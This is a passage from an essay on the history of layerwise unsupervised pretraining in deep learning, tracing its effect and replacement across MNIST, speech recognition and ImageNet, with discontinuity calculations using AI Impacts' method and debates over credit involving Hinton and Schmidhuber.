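Paine and colleagues then turned to STL-10, a dataset designed for testing unsupervised learning. It has 100,000 unlabelled photographs, and they fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled ones at a time, a ratio of 100 to one. With augmentation and dropout already in place, pretraining raised accuracy from 62.01% to 65.88%, a gain of 3.87 points. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, without pretraining, raised it from 62.01% to 68.51%, and adding pretraining then gained only 1.69 points. Even at this ratio, using a simple piece of knowledge about photographs improved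 accuracy more than pretraining did and reduced the gain from pretraining.

Paine and colleagues describe their finding in terms of the ratio of unlabelled to labelled images. On CIFAR-10, however, they kept the number of unlabelled images fixed and raised the ratio only by reducing the number of labelled ones. The results therefore don't show whether pretraining helped because there were many unlabelled images or because there were few labelled ones.

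Across datasets, too, the ratio does not reliably predict how much pretraining helps. Hinton and colleagues pretrained on the same MNIST images they later used with labels, a ratio of one to one, and their networks still made fewer errors with pretraining and dropout than with dropout alone. Le and colleagues had at most about four unlabelled images per labelled one, and pretraining raised their accuracy by two to three points. Their network had a billion weights, and they trained it before Hinton and colleagues published dropout, so it probably had more to gain from an extra regularizer.

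Bengio and colleagues' warning about inputs that have little to do with the labels also applies to photographs. *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) attributes the disappointing record of unsupervised learning to a conflict with the aims of supervised learning. Most unsupervised methods are designed to represent as much of the input as possible, while supervised learning is meant to filter out everything irrelevant to the task. To reconstruct a photograph of a bird, an autoencoder also has to represent the branches and the sky, which takes up units that a classifier could use better.

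Pretraining was therefore most useful when there were too few labels to learn good features from and researchers couldn't make up for the shortage more easily by altering the images. It could add several points of accuracy with a thousand labelled photographs but almost nothing with 50,000, and it still required a separate round of training for every layer.

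## Error rates while the technique was being replaced

In 2006 layerwise pretraining produced the best results on permutation-invariant MNIST. By 2013 researchers at Google were training speech networks with up to 12 hidden layers from random weights, and pretraining did not improve their accuracy. Error rates fell throughout these years, so a chart of them might not show when the method changed.

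New results can fall about where the earlier trend would put them (continuity of performance) without depending on the same method as earlier results (continuity of technique). Someone in 2009 could therefore have extrapolated the falling error rates correctly and still been wrong to build a research programme on RBMs.

### Counting a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies, as evidence on how suddenly AI might improve. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it:

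$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{previous record}}{\text{earlier progress per year}} - \text{years since the previous record}$$

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been growing by two units a year. Five years later, someone reaches 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100.

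The formula subtracts the years that passed, so a century without progress followed by one leap back to the trend line counts as zero. A new record also needs at least two earlier ones to provide a rate for comparison. The researcher has to decide where the trend starts and whether it is a straight line or an exponential curve.

The ten-year threshold is harder to reach in a fast-moving field. If a technology's performance doubles every year, a new method has to improve it about a thousandfold at once to count as ten years of progress. A finding of "no discontinuity" in such a field is therefore compatible with changes that people working in it would call dramatic.

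### Handwritten digits

The table puts the main results on permutation-invariant MNIST in order of date.

| Year | Method | Pretrained | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Support vector machine | no | 1.4% |
| before 2006 | Backpropagation, two hidden layers | no | 1.51% |
| 2006 | DBN | yes | 1.25% |
| 2009 | Deep Boltzmann machine | yes | 0.95% |
| 2011 | Rectified network | no | 1.43% |
| 2012 | Network with dropout | no | about 1.10% |
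| 2012 | Deep Boltzmann machine with dropout | yes | 0.79% |

We can't apply AI Impacts' formula to the arrival of pretraining in 2006, because the table has only one earlier record, but we can apply it to the deep Boltzmann machine. Between 2002 and 2006 the record fell by 0.15 points, or 0.0375 points a year. The deep Boltzmann machine then lowered it from 1.25% to 0.95%, which is 0.30 / 0.0375 = 8 years of progress at that rate. Three years had passed, so the discontinuity is 5 years, half the minimum that AI Impacts would report. Replacing the 1.25% with the 1.2% that Hinton and Salakhutdinov reached in 2006 reduces the discontinuity to 2 years.

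The record error rate fell slightly more slowly from 2009 to 2012 than it had from 2002 to 2009. In the earlier period it fell by 0.064 points a year on average. At that rate, the 0.16-point drop between 2009 and 2012 would have taken 2.5 years instead of 3.

These records don't show the switch away from pretraining because it hadn't happened yet. Every record after 2006 in the table belongs to a pretrained network. A network without pretraining first beat the 2006 DBN in 2012, when Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout, and going without pretraining on this task that year still lowered accuracy by 0.31 points. So the best results on digits showed no break in technique or performance, at least until 2012.

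By 2012 researchers had been testing on the same 10,000 digits for more than a decade, which makes small differences between records even harder to trust. Suppose 20 groups have equally good methods, each with a true error rate of 1.0%, and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 0.1 points. The best of the 20 scores will on average be about 0.81%, and people will remember that one. Real scores on the same digits tend to vary together, so the effect is smaller, but it still lowers the record even when no method has improved.

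The error rate also has a floor, because some digits are so badly written that any method may get them wrong. As the error rate approaches that floor, progress in percentage points has to slow down. This flattening is due to the test set, so it would occur at the same error rate for a pretrained network and for any successor.

### How a network fits into a speech recogniser

Speech recognition is a better case because researchers tested pretraining on much more data, including recordings from products in everyday use, and replaced it within a few years.

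A speech recogniser of the time cut the sound into short overlapping frames, usually a hundred per second. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treated speech as a sequence of hidden states, typically three for each phone (a speech sound, such as the vowel in "cat"). The recogniser used a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a weighted sum of bell curves, to compute the probability $p(o \mid s)$ of observing each frame $o$ in each state $s$.

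A neural network computes the reverse, the probability $P(s \mid o)$ of each state given the frame. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

$$p(o \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid o)}{P(s)} \times \text{const}$$

where $P(s)$ is how common the state is in the training data. If the network gives silence a probability of 0.5 and a certain vowel state 0.1, silence seems the better guess. But if silence makes up a quarter of all frames and the vowel state only a thousandth, the scores after division are 2 and 100, so the frame is far better evidence for the vowel.

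The network could therefore replace the GMM while the rest of the recogniser stayed the same, which made it easy to compare the two fairly. It also meant that labelling the network's training data took little extra work, since an existing recogniser could align recordings with their transcripts and assign a state to every frame.

### TIMIT and voice search

The first results came from TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences on which researchers measured the share of phones a system got wrong. *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition* (Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, 2009) applied DBNs to it. Their longer paper, *Acoustic Modeling using Deep Belief Networks*, applied the 2006 recipe to windows of several frames, with the HMM states as labels for fine-tuning. The network recognised phones better than GMMs did.

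In 2010, people were still breaking records by improving the pretraining. An RBM with ordinary Gaussian inputs does not model how the energy at different frequencies varies together. *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine* added a first layer that does, put a standard DBN on top, and reached a phone error rate of 20.5% on TIMIT, then the best published result for a system not adapted to individual speakers.

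Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012), in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*, credit the success of DBNs to fine-tuning as a neural network, many hidden layers, and generative pretraining. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2*, summarise the TIMIT experiments, which used three to eight hidden layers. Several hidden layers always did better than one, and pretraining always lowered the error rate. TIMIT has only a few hours of speech, so the benefit of pretraining is what the results on small sets of images would suggest.

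Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Toronto then trained on 24 hours of real queries, recorded from a mobile app for Bing voice search. People used the app to ask for businesses and places, usually in two or three words. The researchers' best network, which had five hidden layers, got 69.6% of the test queries entirely right, compared with 63.8% for the best GMM system, so it made 16% fewer errors.

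Most of this improvement had little to do with pretraining. The team's GMM system used triphone states, which distinguish a phone by its neighbours, so that the vowels in "cat" and "man" have different states. Earlier neural networks had mostly predicted plain phone states. Switching the labels from plain phone states to triphone states was enough to raise the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer from 59.3% to 68.1% of queries on the development set, above the GMM system's 65.5%. Pretraining made no real difference to a network that shallow.

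With two hidden layers, pretraining raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.6%. The pretrained network also misclassified fewer frames (31.13% against 32.83%), although its loss was higher (1.73 bits per frame against 1.18). Those losses are probably for the training data. If so, this is the same regularization effect that Erhan and colleagues had found on digits.

### Switchboard and pretraining with labels

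Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, applied the same kind of pretrained network to Switchboard, a collection of recorded phone conversations. Spontaneous conversation is much harder to transcribe than a two-word query. Word error rate, the usual measure, counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. The network lowered it from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of a third.

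In a follow-up paper, *Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription*, Seide, Li and colleagues (2011) examined where this gain came from. They used 309 hours of training data and 9,304 triphone states. On their development set, the error rate was 23.6% for a GMM system, 22.4% for a network with a single wide hidden layer, and 17.1% for a network with the same number of weights spread over seven layers. Both networks were pretrained, so the 5.3-point difference between them came from depth, and it made up most of the 6.5-point improvement over the GMM.

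They also trained networks of each depth without pretraining. This made little difference with one hidden layer, but it raised the error rate by almost 2 points with two or three. The gap shrank as they added more layers, to 0.3 points with seven.

This is the reverse of the pattern on MNIST, where networks without pretraining got worse as they got deeper. Seide and colleagues attribute it to flaws in the pretraining. Contrastive divergence is an approximation, and so is passing probabilities instead of samples to the next layer, so every additional RBM adds some error. This may be part of the explanation, but they don't test it separately, and it can't be all of it, because the pretrained networks kept improving up to seven layers. The networks without pretraining must have improved even faster.

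The amount of labelled data probably explains more. At the usual hundred frames per second, 309 hours contain about 111 million labelled frames. A label for one of 9,304 states carries at most 13.2 bits, so the labels supply at most 1.5 billion bits for the network's 45 million weights, or about 32 bits per weight. For the 2006 network on MNIST, the figure was 0.12. Neighbouring frames usually have the same state, so the real figure for speech is much lower, but even a tenth of 32 bits would be more than 20 times the MNIST figure. So the argument Hinton and colleagues made in 2006 about the scarcity of labels didn't apply to Switchboard.

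With so many labels, one could also pretrain on them. Seide and colleagues call their procedure discriminative pretraining:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer to predict the states, stopping after a single pass through the data. Use a large learning rate.
2. Remove the output layer and put a new hidden layer and a new output layer on top, both with random weights.
3. Train the whole network again for a short time, including the layers that were there before.
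4. Repeat until the network is deep enough, and then train it fully.

At seven layers, the new procedure lowered the error rate by 0.3 points compared with RBM pretraining. On MNIST, layerwise training with labels had done clearly worse than unsupervised layerwise training. Bengio and colleagues thought this was because layers discarded information that later layers would need. The new procedure avoids this problem by stopping before a layer has specialised much and by letting the lower layers change again when new ones are added. Seide and colleagues got worse results from an earlier version, in which they trained the network to convergence at every stage.

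For two tasks, researchers reported error rates for the same network with and without pretraining, so the tasks can be compared. All the figures are for development sets.

| | Bing voice search | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24 hours | 309 hours |
| Hidden layers | 2 | 7 |
| What counts as an error | a query not entirely right | a wrong, missing or extra word |
| GMM system | 34.5% | 23.6% |
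| Network without pretraining | 31.8% | 17.4% |
| Network with RBM pretraining | 30.4% | 17.1% |
| Pretraining's share of the total gain | 34% | 5% |

On Switchboard, a team could have achieved 95% of the improvement without pretraining. The difference between the columns isn't due only to more data, because the networks also differ in depth, and pretraining had lowered the Switchboard error rate by nearly 2 points for networks with two hidden layers. Seide and colleagues give no margins of error, so the gap of 0.3 points may be partly noise.

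They concluded that pretraining "helps but is not critical" for beating GMMs. Even so, the networks became known as pretrained networks, and speech researchers kept pretraining them. In *Application of pretrained deep neural networks to large vocabulary speech recognition* (2012), Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues at Google pretrained a DBN for a system with 5,870 hours of voice search recordings, which beat Google's best GMM system. They had 19 times as much data as Seide and colleagues. The same year, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM presented deep networks as a better replacement for GMMs in a joint overview, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012).

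### Rectified units in speech

A year later, Google researchers reported in *On Rectified Linear Units for Speech Processing* (Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues) that they no longer needed pretraining. The paper shared three authors with Jaitly's and used the same decoding setup. The researchers complained that RBM training is laborious and that it is hard to tell when an RBM has converged. Their networks had 2,560 rectified units in each layer. They started from random weights and trained the networks on several hundred hours of speech, for a week on about 400 machines.

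| Hidden layers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 16.0% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The deeper networks learned more slowly and were given no extra training time, so the slight rise in error after eight layers may not reflect a real limit on depth. Sigmoid networks reached 11.8% with four hidden layers, but with eight or more the training got stuck, and the error rate after a week was 12.0%. Zeiler and colleagues treat a difference of 0.1 points as statistically significant on their data.

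They then pretrained a rectified network, using a sparse autoencoder for each layer instead of an RBM. A linear classifier identified the state of 28.5% of frames from the raw input, 37.8% from one layer of learned features and 39.2% from three. A few units had become rough detectors of particular phones, although pretraining used no labels. But when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network from these weights, it learned faster at first and ended up no more accurate than without pretraining. Evidently, the network could learn features at least as good from hundreds of hours of labeled speech alone.

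Zeiler and colleagues did not report an error rate for the pretrained network, and they measured its accuracy after only a few hours of training. They suggested that unsupervised learning might still help in languages with little labelled speech.

Also in 2013, Dahl, Sainath and Hinton trained networks with rectified units and dropout on 50 hours of broadcast news. These networks did better than sigmoid networks without dropout. Because the networks differed in both their units and their use of dropout, we can't tell from this comparison how much each change contributed.

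In his talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) put the total reduction in errors on Switchboard at over 40% relative to GMMs and called it arguably the largest gain from a single technology in speech recognition. By then, that technology combined triphone states, many layers, fast hardware and some way of starting the training. RBM pretraining could be removed without users of the product noticing.

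The error rates of 20.5%, 18.5% and 10.9% don't form a single trend, because they are for phones on TIMIT, words in phone calls and words in voice searches, respectively. There are too few comparable points to apply AI Impacts' formula. In the speech experiments that kept the data and network the same, replacing pretraining was worth a few tenths of a percentage point.

### ImageNet in 2011 and 2012

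The error rate seems to have fallen abruptly only in the ImageNet competition. The best top-5 error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet brought it down to 16.4% without outside images and 15.3% with them.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* uses the figure of 16.4% and calculates the jump on three scales. The first is the error rate itself, which may not be the best scale for progress, because going from 50% to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%. So AI Impacts also used the logarithm of the error rate, on which every halving counts the same, and the reciprocal, on which later halvings count for more.

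| Scale | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | Years of progress | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.4 points | 9.4 points | 3.9 | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4 years |
| Reciprocal | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 years |

None of these reaches ten years, so by AI Impacts' definition the most famous result in deep learning was not a substantial discontinuity. This conclusion is fragile because the "earlier trend" is the difference between two winners in consecutive years. If the 2011 winner's error rate had been one percentage point higher, at 26.8%, the discontinuity on the reciprocal scale would be almost 12 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that with so little history, the shape of the earlier curve is entirely ambiguous.

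The jump can't be credited to abandoning pretraining, because the winners of 2010 and 2011 didn't use pretrained deep networks. They used hand-designed image features with a fairly simple classifier on top. AlexNet replaced that whole approach, along with the hardware and the ways of limiting overfitting. Nobody entered a pretrained version of AlexNet for comparison, so the competition doesn't show how dropping pretraining affected the error rates of deep networks.

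Le and colleagues' network, the closest thing to a test, did better on ImageNet with pretraining than without. This suggests that leaving out pretraining in 2011 would have made such a network worse, and that AlexNet's advantage came from something other than leaving it out.

### Whether overlapping techniques make progress smooth

There is a general argument for why a field can switch techniques without a jump in performance. Each technique improves quickly at first and then levels off. While it levels off, people develop another one, which starts out worse and catches up. When the new technique overtakes the old one, the two are equally good, so the record error rate can start to fall faster but can't jump.

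Suppose an old method has error rates of 20%, 15%, 12%, 11% and 10.5% in five successive years, and a new one has 30%, 20%, 13%, 9% and 7%. The best error rate each year is then 20%, 15%, 12%, 9% and 7%, which looks like one steady trend even though the best method changed between the third year and the fourth. The trend looks steady only because people tested the new method in public all along. If its inventors had kept it to themselves until the fifth year, the best public error rates in the last three years would have been 12%, 11% and 7%, with a visible drop at the end.

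The history of pretraining fits part of this argument. Researchers published results for networks without pretraining while those networks still had higher error rates, partly because they needed baselines for pretraining. The gap closed gradually on MNIST and, as the networks got deeper, on Switchboard. By the time speech researchers dropped pretraining, the two methods differed by only 0.3 points, so the switch couldn't change the error rate much.

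Pretraining was still setting records when people stopped using it, which is evidence against the argument's further assumption that the technique had plateaued. On MNIST, the pretrained deep Boltzmann machine's error rate fell from 0.95% to 0.79% in 2012, in the paper that introduced dropout.

Their stated reasons had more to do with convenience. Zeiler and colleagues wanted to get rid of a laborious extra phase of training. Seide and colleagues liked discriminative pretraining partly because it let them concentrate on improving "one single unified algorithm". A change that saves researchers' time but leaves accuracy about the same will not appear in a chart of error rates. Nobody charted the working hours needed to train a good network, where the change might have appeared as a jump.

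The main objection to any claim of smooth progress is that one can usually find a smooth curve by choosing the benchmark and the measure afterwards. On Switchboard, for example, the first deep network had an error rate of 18.5%, compared with 27.4% for a GMM system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. But Seide and colleagues also had a GMM system with an error rate of 18.6%. It was trained on 2,000 hours, made several passes over each recording and adapted to the speaker. Compared with that system, the deep network improved the record by 0.1 points. Both comparisons are correct, but the first is fairer to the method, while the second reflects what a customer with access to the best system would have noticed.

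AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) contains more extreme cases. The tonnage of British warships between 1637 and 1876 has eleven substantial discontinuities if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself rises. The amount of data that cables could carry across the Atlantic grew without a substantial discontinuity from 1956 to 2018, although optical fibre replaced copper during that time. However, the first telegraph cable in 1858 increased the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic by more than 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fibre improved an existing technology, whereas before the telegraph cable a message had to travel by ship.

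Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on the time scale. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of the world economy, whose growth over 10,000 years fits a hyperbola. That curve has no break, but someone who knew only the first 9,700 years and drew a straight line through them would call the last 300 a discontinuity.

The choice of trends can also make jumps look more common than they are. AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and found at least one substantial discontinuity in 20 of 38. That share is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate for technology in general.

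Fixing the benchmark and the measure in advance protects against picking a flattering curve, but it can leave out tasks that later turn out to matter. A researcher in 2006 would probably have chosen MNIST and seen error rates fall fairly smoothly over the next six years. That researcher couldn't have chosen ImageNet, which came out only in 2009, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. For pretraining, the most reliable evidence is therefore the direct comparison of one network with and without it, because this doesn't depend on a trend line.

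Those comparisons also have a weakness, because the answer changes with the amount of data, as it did for Paine and colleagues' image classifiers. The same question has come up in recent work on language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tests whether the largest gains of the past decade came from many small improvements that help equally at any size, or from a few innovations that help more as computation grows. It compares three kinds of model over a range of sizes: the LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard before 2017; a current Transformer, the design behind today's language models; and a Transformer without the improvements made since 2017.

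If an innovation's benefit depends on scale, a comparison at one scale can't show how much it contributed to progress overall. Pretraining helped less as datasets grew, so much of its advantage had disappeared before anyone removed it. This is probably the main reason removing it changed error rates so little.

In some settings, researchers have also stopped using dropout, which had partly replaced layerwise pretraining. In these experiments, the researchers set the LSTM's dropout to zero because a model trained on large amounts of web text hardly overfits, and this improved the LSTM.

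## Whether layerwise pretraining was needed, and what survived of it

By 2013, researchers with enough labelled data could leave out layerwise pretraining and lose little or no accuracy. It doesn't follow that they could have done so from the beginning. Hinton thinks pretraining led researchers to deep learning and then became unnecessary. But its replacements were so simple that researchers might have developed deep supervised networks without it, perhaps sooner.

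### Historical enzymes

In *Boltzmann Machines*, the slides for his Nobel lecture, Hinton (2024) compared stacked RBMs to an enzyme because they helped researchers make the transition to deep learning, and afterwards nobody needed them. On stage he called them "historical enzymes" (*Transcript of Nobel Prize Lecture*, Hinton, 2024).

An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction, usually by a lot, but the same reaction could happen without it and would produce the same thing. If the comparison holds, pretraining made deep learning arrive sooner, but it would have arrived anyway, and the fact that people later dropped pretraining is no evidence against it. The obstacle Hinton has in mind was largely disbelief. He says RBMs took people "from thinking that deep neural networks would never work" to seeing that they could.

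LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) had already said much the same in a review for *Nature*. They wrote that unsupervised learning "had a catalytic effect in reviving interest in deep learning", but that the successes of purely supervised learning had since overshadowed it. Once deep learning was respectable again, they said, pretraining turned out to be "only needed for small data sets". All three had worked on pretraining, and "catalytic" is a generous word for a method they had abandoned. Still, their claim is modest, because it doesn't say that deep networks were impossible to train any other way.

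In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, and people working on vision and speech ignored them. They commonly expected gradient descent to get trapped in poor local minima. A deep network that beat the support vector machine on a familiar benchmark was evidence against this, even though it misclassified only 15 fewer digits.

A similarly small lead mattered in speech recognition. Hinton's students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed got their first results on TIMIT in 2009. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton say in their 2021 Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, that the pretrained networks only slightly outperformed the best existing systems, but this was enough to renew the interest of several leading speech groups. Hinton's students then joined some of those groups, and by 2012 Google was using a system based on stacked RBMs in Android phones.

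Several of the replacements also came out of work on pretraining. Nair and Hinton adopted rectified units to improve RBMs. Raina and colleagues moved neural networks to modern graphics processors in order to pretrain them. Glorot and Bengio investigated random initial weights in a laboratory that had spent years studying why pretraining helped. Dropout came from Hinton's group, and *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) compared its random noise to the noise in a stack of denoising autoencoders.

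Pretrained networks also gave researchers a target. Before 2006, someone whose five-layer network failed couldn't tell whether the training was at fault or depth was no use for the task. A pretrained network of the same size that worked showed that good weights existed. Martens, and later Sutskever and colleagues, tested their optimizers on the deep autoencoders of 2006, which were a good test because pretraining had succeeded on them where plain gradient descent had failed.

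This history only partly supports the catalyst view. Rectified units, for example, did not depend on pretraining. The Turing lecture mentions that neuroscientists had long hypothesised them and that researchers had already used them in convolutional networks. Convolutional networks, CUDA and ImageNet's labels were also developed without RBMs. And a group that spends six years on deep networks will probably find ways to improve them, whatever method it starts with.

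Early success with pretraining must have helped keep these groups working on deep networks, but so did funding. LeCun and colleagues credit the revival to researchers whom the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research had brought together, so the funder's patience may have contributed to it.

### Simple fixes, found late

In their 2012 review, Bengio and colleagues listed recent deep networks that had done well without layerwise pretraining. They thought these results fitted the idea that pretraining acts as a prior, which matters less when labels are plentiful. But they also asked "why this had not been discovered earlier", and left the question open.

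Whether layerwise pretraining was needed is an awkward question because some of the fixes were small changes that nobody needed an RBM to try. Glorot and Bengio only made the initial weights somewhat larger, a rectified unit replaces an exponential function with a comparison to zero, and momentum dates from 1964.

Hinton has put his name to four explanations of what had been wrong, and none of them is a lack of unsupervised learning. In 2013 he and his co-authors blamed poorly scaled initial weights, and in 2017 too little labelled data and far too little computation. The Turing lecture adds the choice of units, describing it as "an unexpected and pleasant surprise" that rectified units made deep networks easy to train without layerwise pretraining. Improving data and computers took years and a great deal of money, but anyone could have changed the initial weights and the units quickly.

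Sander Dieleman, who had won a Kaggle competition on classifying galaxies, wrote in a comment in FastML's *Deep learning these days* that deep networks had become "a lot more similar to their 80's cousins". He said the main differences were in their units and regularization. Rectified units reduce the vanishing gradient problem and dropout reduces overfitting, and he called these problems "precisely the two issues pre-training sought to solve". On this account, the field spent about six years on pretraining before returning to networks much like those of the 1980s.

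According to LeCun and colleagues, the poor local minima that people had feared are rarely a problem in large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. The loss surface seems to contain mostly saddle points, and almost all of those where training might get stuck have similar losses. This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 explanation from Bengio's group, which blamed poor minima or plateaus. It fits better with Erhan and colleagues' later account, because two solutions with the same training loss can still perform differently on new images.

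Another criticism of pretraining is that it left many people with a new discouraging belief. Before 2006, people thought nobody could train deep networks, and afterwards many thought pretraining was the only way to do it. Schmidhuber recalls that a reviewer called the 2010 result of Cireşan and colleagues a wake-up call for the field, which suggests that the new belief had taken hold within four years. Comparisons at the time encouraged this belief because they set carefully tuned pretraining against random weights drawn from a poor range. While pretraining kept winning, few people had much reason to improve random initialization.

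According to the 2012 review, researchers had seriously investigated how to train deep architectures only since 2006, apart from convolutional networks. So the fixes stayed undiscovered mostly because hardly anyone was looking for them, and pretraining prompted people to look. Researchers had backpropagation for twenty years without finding better initial weights for deep networks, then found them within four years of having pretrained networks to compare with. Computers were also much faster by 2010, so pretraining can't explain all of the difference.

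### Schmidhuber's stack of 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group in Lugano trained the plain digit networks of 2010, believes the field had been through all this before. In 1991 he built what he calls a neural history compressor, a stack of recurrent networks that learn without labels. It works roughly like this:

1. The lowest network reads a sequence and learns to predict the next input.
2. Inputs that it predicts correctly add no information, so it passes up only the ones it failed to predict, along with their timing.
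3. The next network learns to predict this shorter sequence, and so on up the stack.
4. The top network learns the actual task from labels, using the shortest version of the sequence.

Suppose the right answer depends on a symbol 100 steps back, and the lowest network can predict 95 of every 100 symbols. The next network then receives only the five that the lowest network cannot predict, so its error signal has to travel back about five steps instead of 100. Judging by Hochreiter's experiments, that could make an otherwise infeasible task feasible.

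Schmidhuber (2015) argues in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* that the compressor was very close in spirit to the pretraining of 2006, and that LeCun, Bengio and Hinton should have said so in their review. The two methods are similar in that both train a stack without labels, give each level a representation of what the level below has learned, and use labels only at the end. But their purposes were a little different, because the compressor shortens the path of the error signal, while a stack of RBMs keeps the path the same length and starts from better weights.

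In the 1990s his group largely replaced the compressor with the LSTM, which learned from labels alone. An LSTM contains memory cells, each connected to itself with a weight of one, and other units learn when a cell should clear its contents. Because of the weight of one, the error signal can keep its size across any number of steps. If it shrank to 0.9 of its size at every step, only about 0.00003 of it would remain after 100 steps.

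*My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (Schmidhuber, 2013) says the LSTM could also learn tasks that the 1991 system could not. In 2009 Schmidhuber's student Alex Graves won three handwriting-recognition contests with stacks of LSTMs, which were, to Schmidhuber's knowledge, the first deep learning system to win an official international contest. He says "history repeated itself" around 2010, when purely supervised feedforward networks took over from pretrained ones.

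However, the two replacements happened for different reasons. Schmidhuber thinks the 2010 result suggests that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms. His earlier example suggests the opposite, because the LSTM succeeded through a new design.

That design also took a long time to reach other networks. akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, recounts Schmidhuber's claim that a line runs from the LSTM to Highway Networks, which he published with Rupesh Srivastava and Klaus Greff in May 2015, and on to ResNet in December of that year. A ResNet adds the input of a block of layers back to its output:

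$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + f(h_{\text{in}})$$

The error signal can therefore skip the block through the first term, whose slope is exactly one, even if the gradient through $f$ has vanished. The Turing lecture gives these residual connections, together with rectified units, as the reason pretraining's help with optimization matters much less today. Schmidhuber's group had published a remedy for vanishing gradients in 1997, but nobody made it a standard part of feedforward networks for another 18 years.

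Schmidhuber also claims priority for other researchers. He credits Dana Ballard with unsupervised stacks of autoencoders in 1987, and Maclin and Shavlik with pretraining a feedforward network in 1995. The essay that akmaier describes, which contains figures from January 2026, still maintains that unsupervised pretraining predates its usual citations by decades. After the 2024 Nobel Prize, Schmidhuber accused Hopfield and Hinton of republishing methods by Ivakhnenko and Shun-ichi Amari without credit. Ciavarella reproduces his statement in *Plagiarism in Nobel prize award on Artificial intelligence?*. The earlier appearance of an idea doesn't show that later researchers took it from that work, but a complaint about missing citations can be fair even if they didn't.

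Earlier papers had presented versions of pretraining in 1987, 1991 and 1995, but no revival followed, so the idea alone was not enough to start one. Schmidhuber himself says that everybody had to wait for faster computers before very deep learning made commercial sense. In 2006 a single processor could just about train a network that beat the support vector machine on MNIST, which may explain why the idea persuaded so many more people that time.

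### What a laboratory could have done in 2006

Some of the replacements needed only an idea, while others needed machines or data that didn't exist yet. The largest network of Cireşan and colleagues gives a rough measure of the computing power involved. Training it took more than $10^{15}$ weight updates, which would have taken an ordinary processor about six months. A processor from 2006 would have been somewhat slower, but processing the images in batches would have sped up training, so the estimates below could be several times too high or too low.

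Cireşan and colleagues' smallest network, trained on distorted digits, reached 0.49% error after 23 hours on a graphics processor. On a processor a fortieth as fast, training would have taken about 38 days. That is long compared with the week or so Hinton and colleagues needed to train their deep belief net in 2006, but a patient group could have done it, and Simard's group had been distorting digits since 2003. The largest network would have been much less practical, since one failed attempt would have taken half a year.

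**Dropout.** A network with two hidden layers of 800 units has about 1.3 million weights. Hinton and colleagues trained their dropout networks for 3,000 passes through 60,000 images, so the number of weight updates is

$$3{,}000 \times 60{,}000 \times 1.3 \times 10^6 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{14}$$

or about six weeks on an ordinary processor. The reward would have been about 110 errors on permutation-invariant MNIST, compared with 140 for the support vector machine and 125 for the deep belief net. It looks, then, as if someone in 2006 could have beaten both on the benchmark that revived deep networks, with no unsupervised learning and the computers of the day. They would have needed to think of dropout, and to believe in it enough to spend weeks on each attempt.

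Better initial weights and rectified units required no extra computation, but their results on MNIST would not have stood out. Without pretraining, even networks with rectified units only matched the support vector machine, so a researcher who found both fixes in 2006 might not have published them.

The deep autoencoders would have made a better demonstration. Chapelle and Erhan found in 2011 that the one for curves needed only tanh units and the wider range of initial weights to reach a lower training error than the pretrained original. A better random start could therefore probably have produced the *Science* paper's most striking result, though training would have been slow.

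The data for speech recognition existed by the early 1990s, when the Switchboard conversations were recorded. But one pass over 111 million frames with a network of 45 million weights takes about $5 \times 10^{15}$ weight updates, or two and a half years on one processor. Even if batches had made this ten times faster, the pass would have taken three months. A company with a large cluster might have managed it, but a university group could not have before graphics processors became easy to program in 2007.

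Data was also missing for photographs until ImageNet appeared in 2009. According to the 2012 review, AlexNet's training involved more than 100 million presentations of an image. With 60 million weights, that is at least $6 \times 10^{15}$ weight updates, or three years of computation. The true figure is higher because a convolutional network uses the same weights at many positions in the image.

| Replacement | Time on one ordinary processor | What else was missing in 2006 |
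|---|---|---|
| Wider initial weights | no extra time per update | the idea |
| Momentum | almost no extra time per update | nothing |
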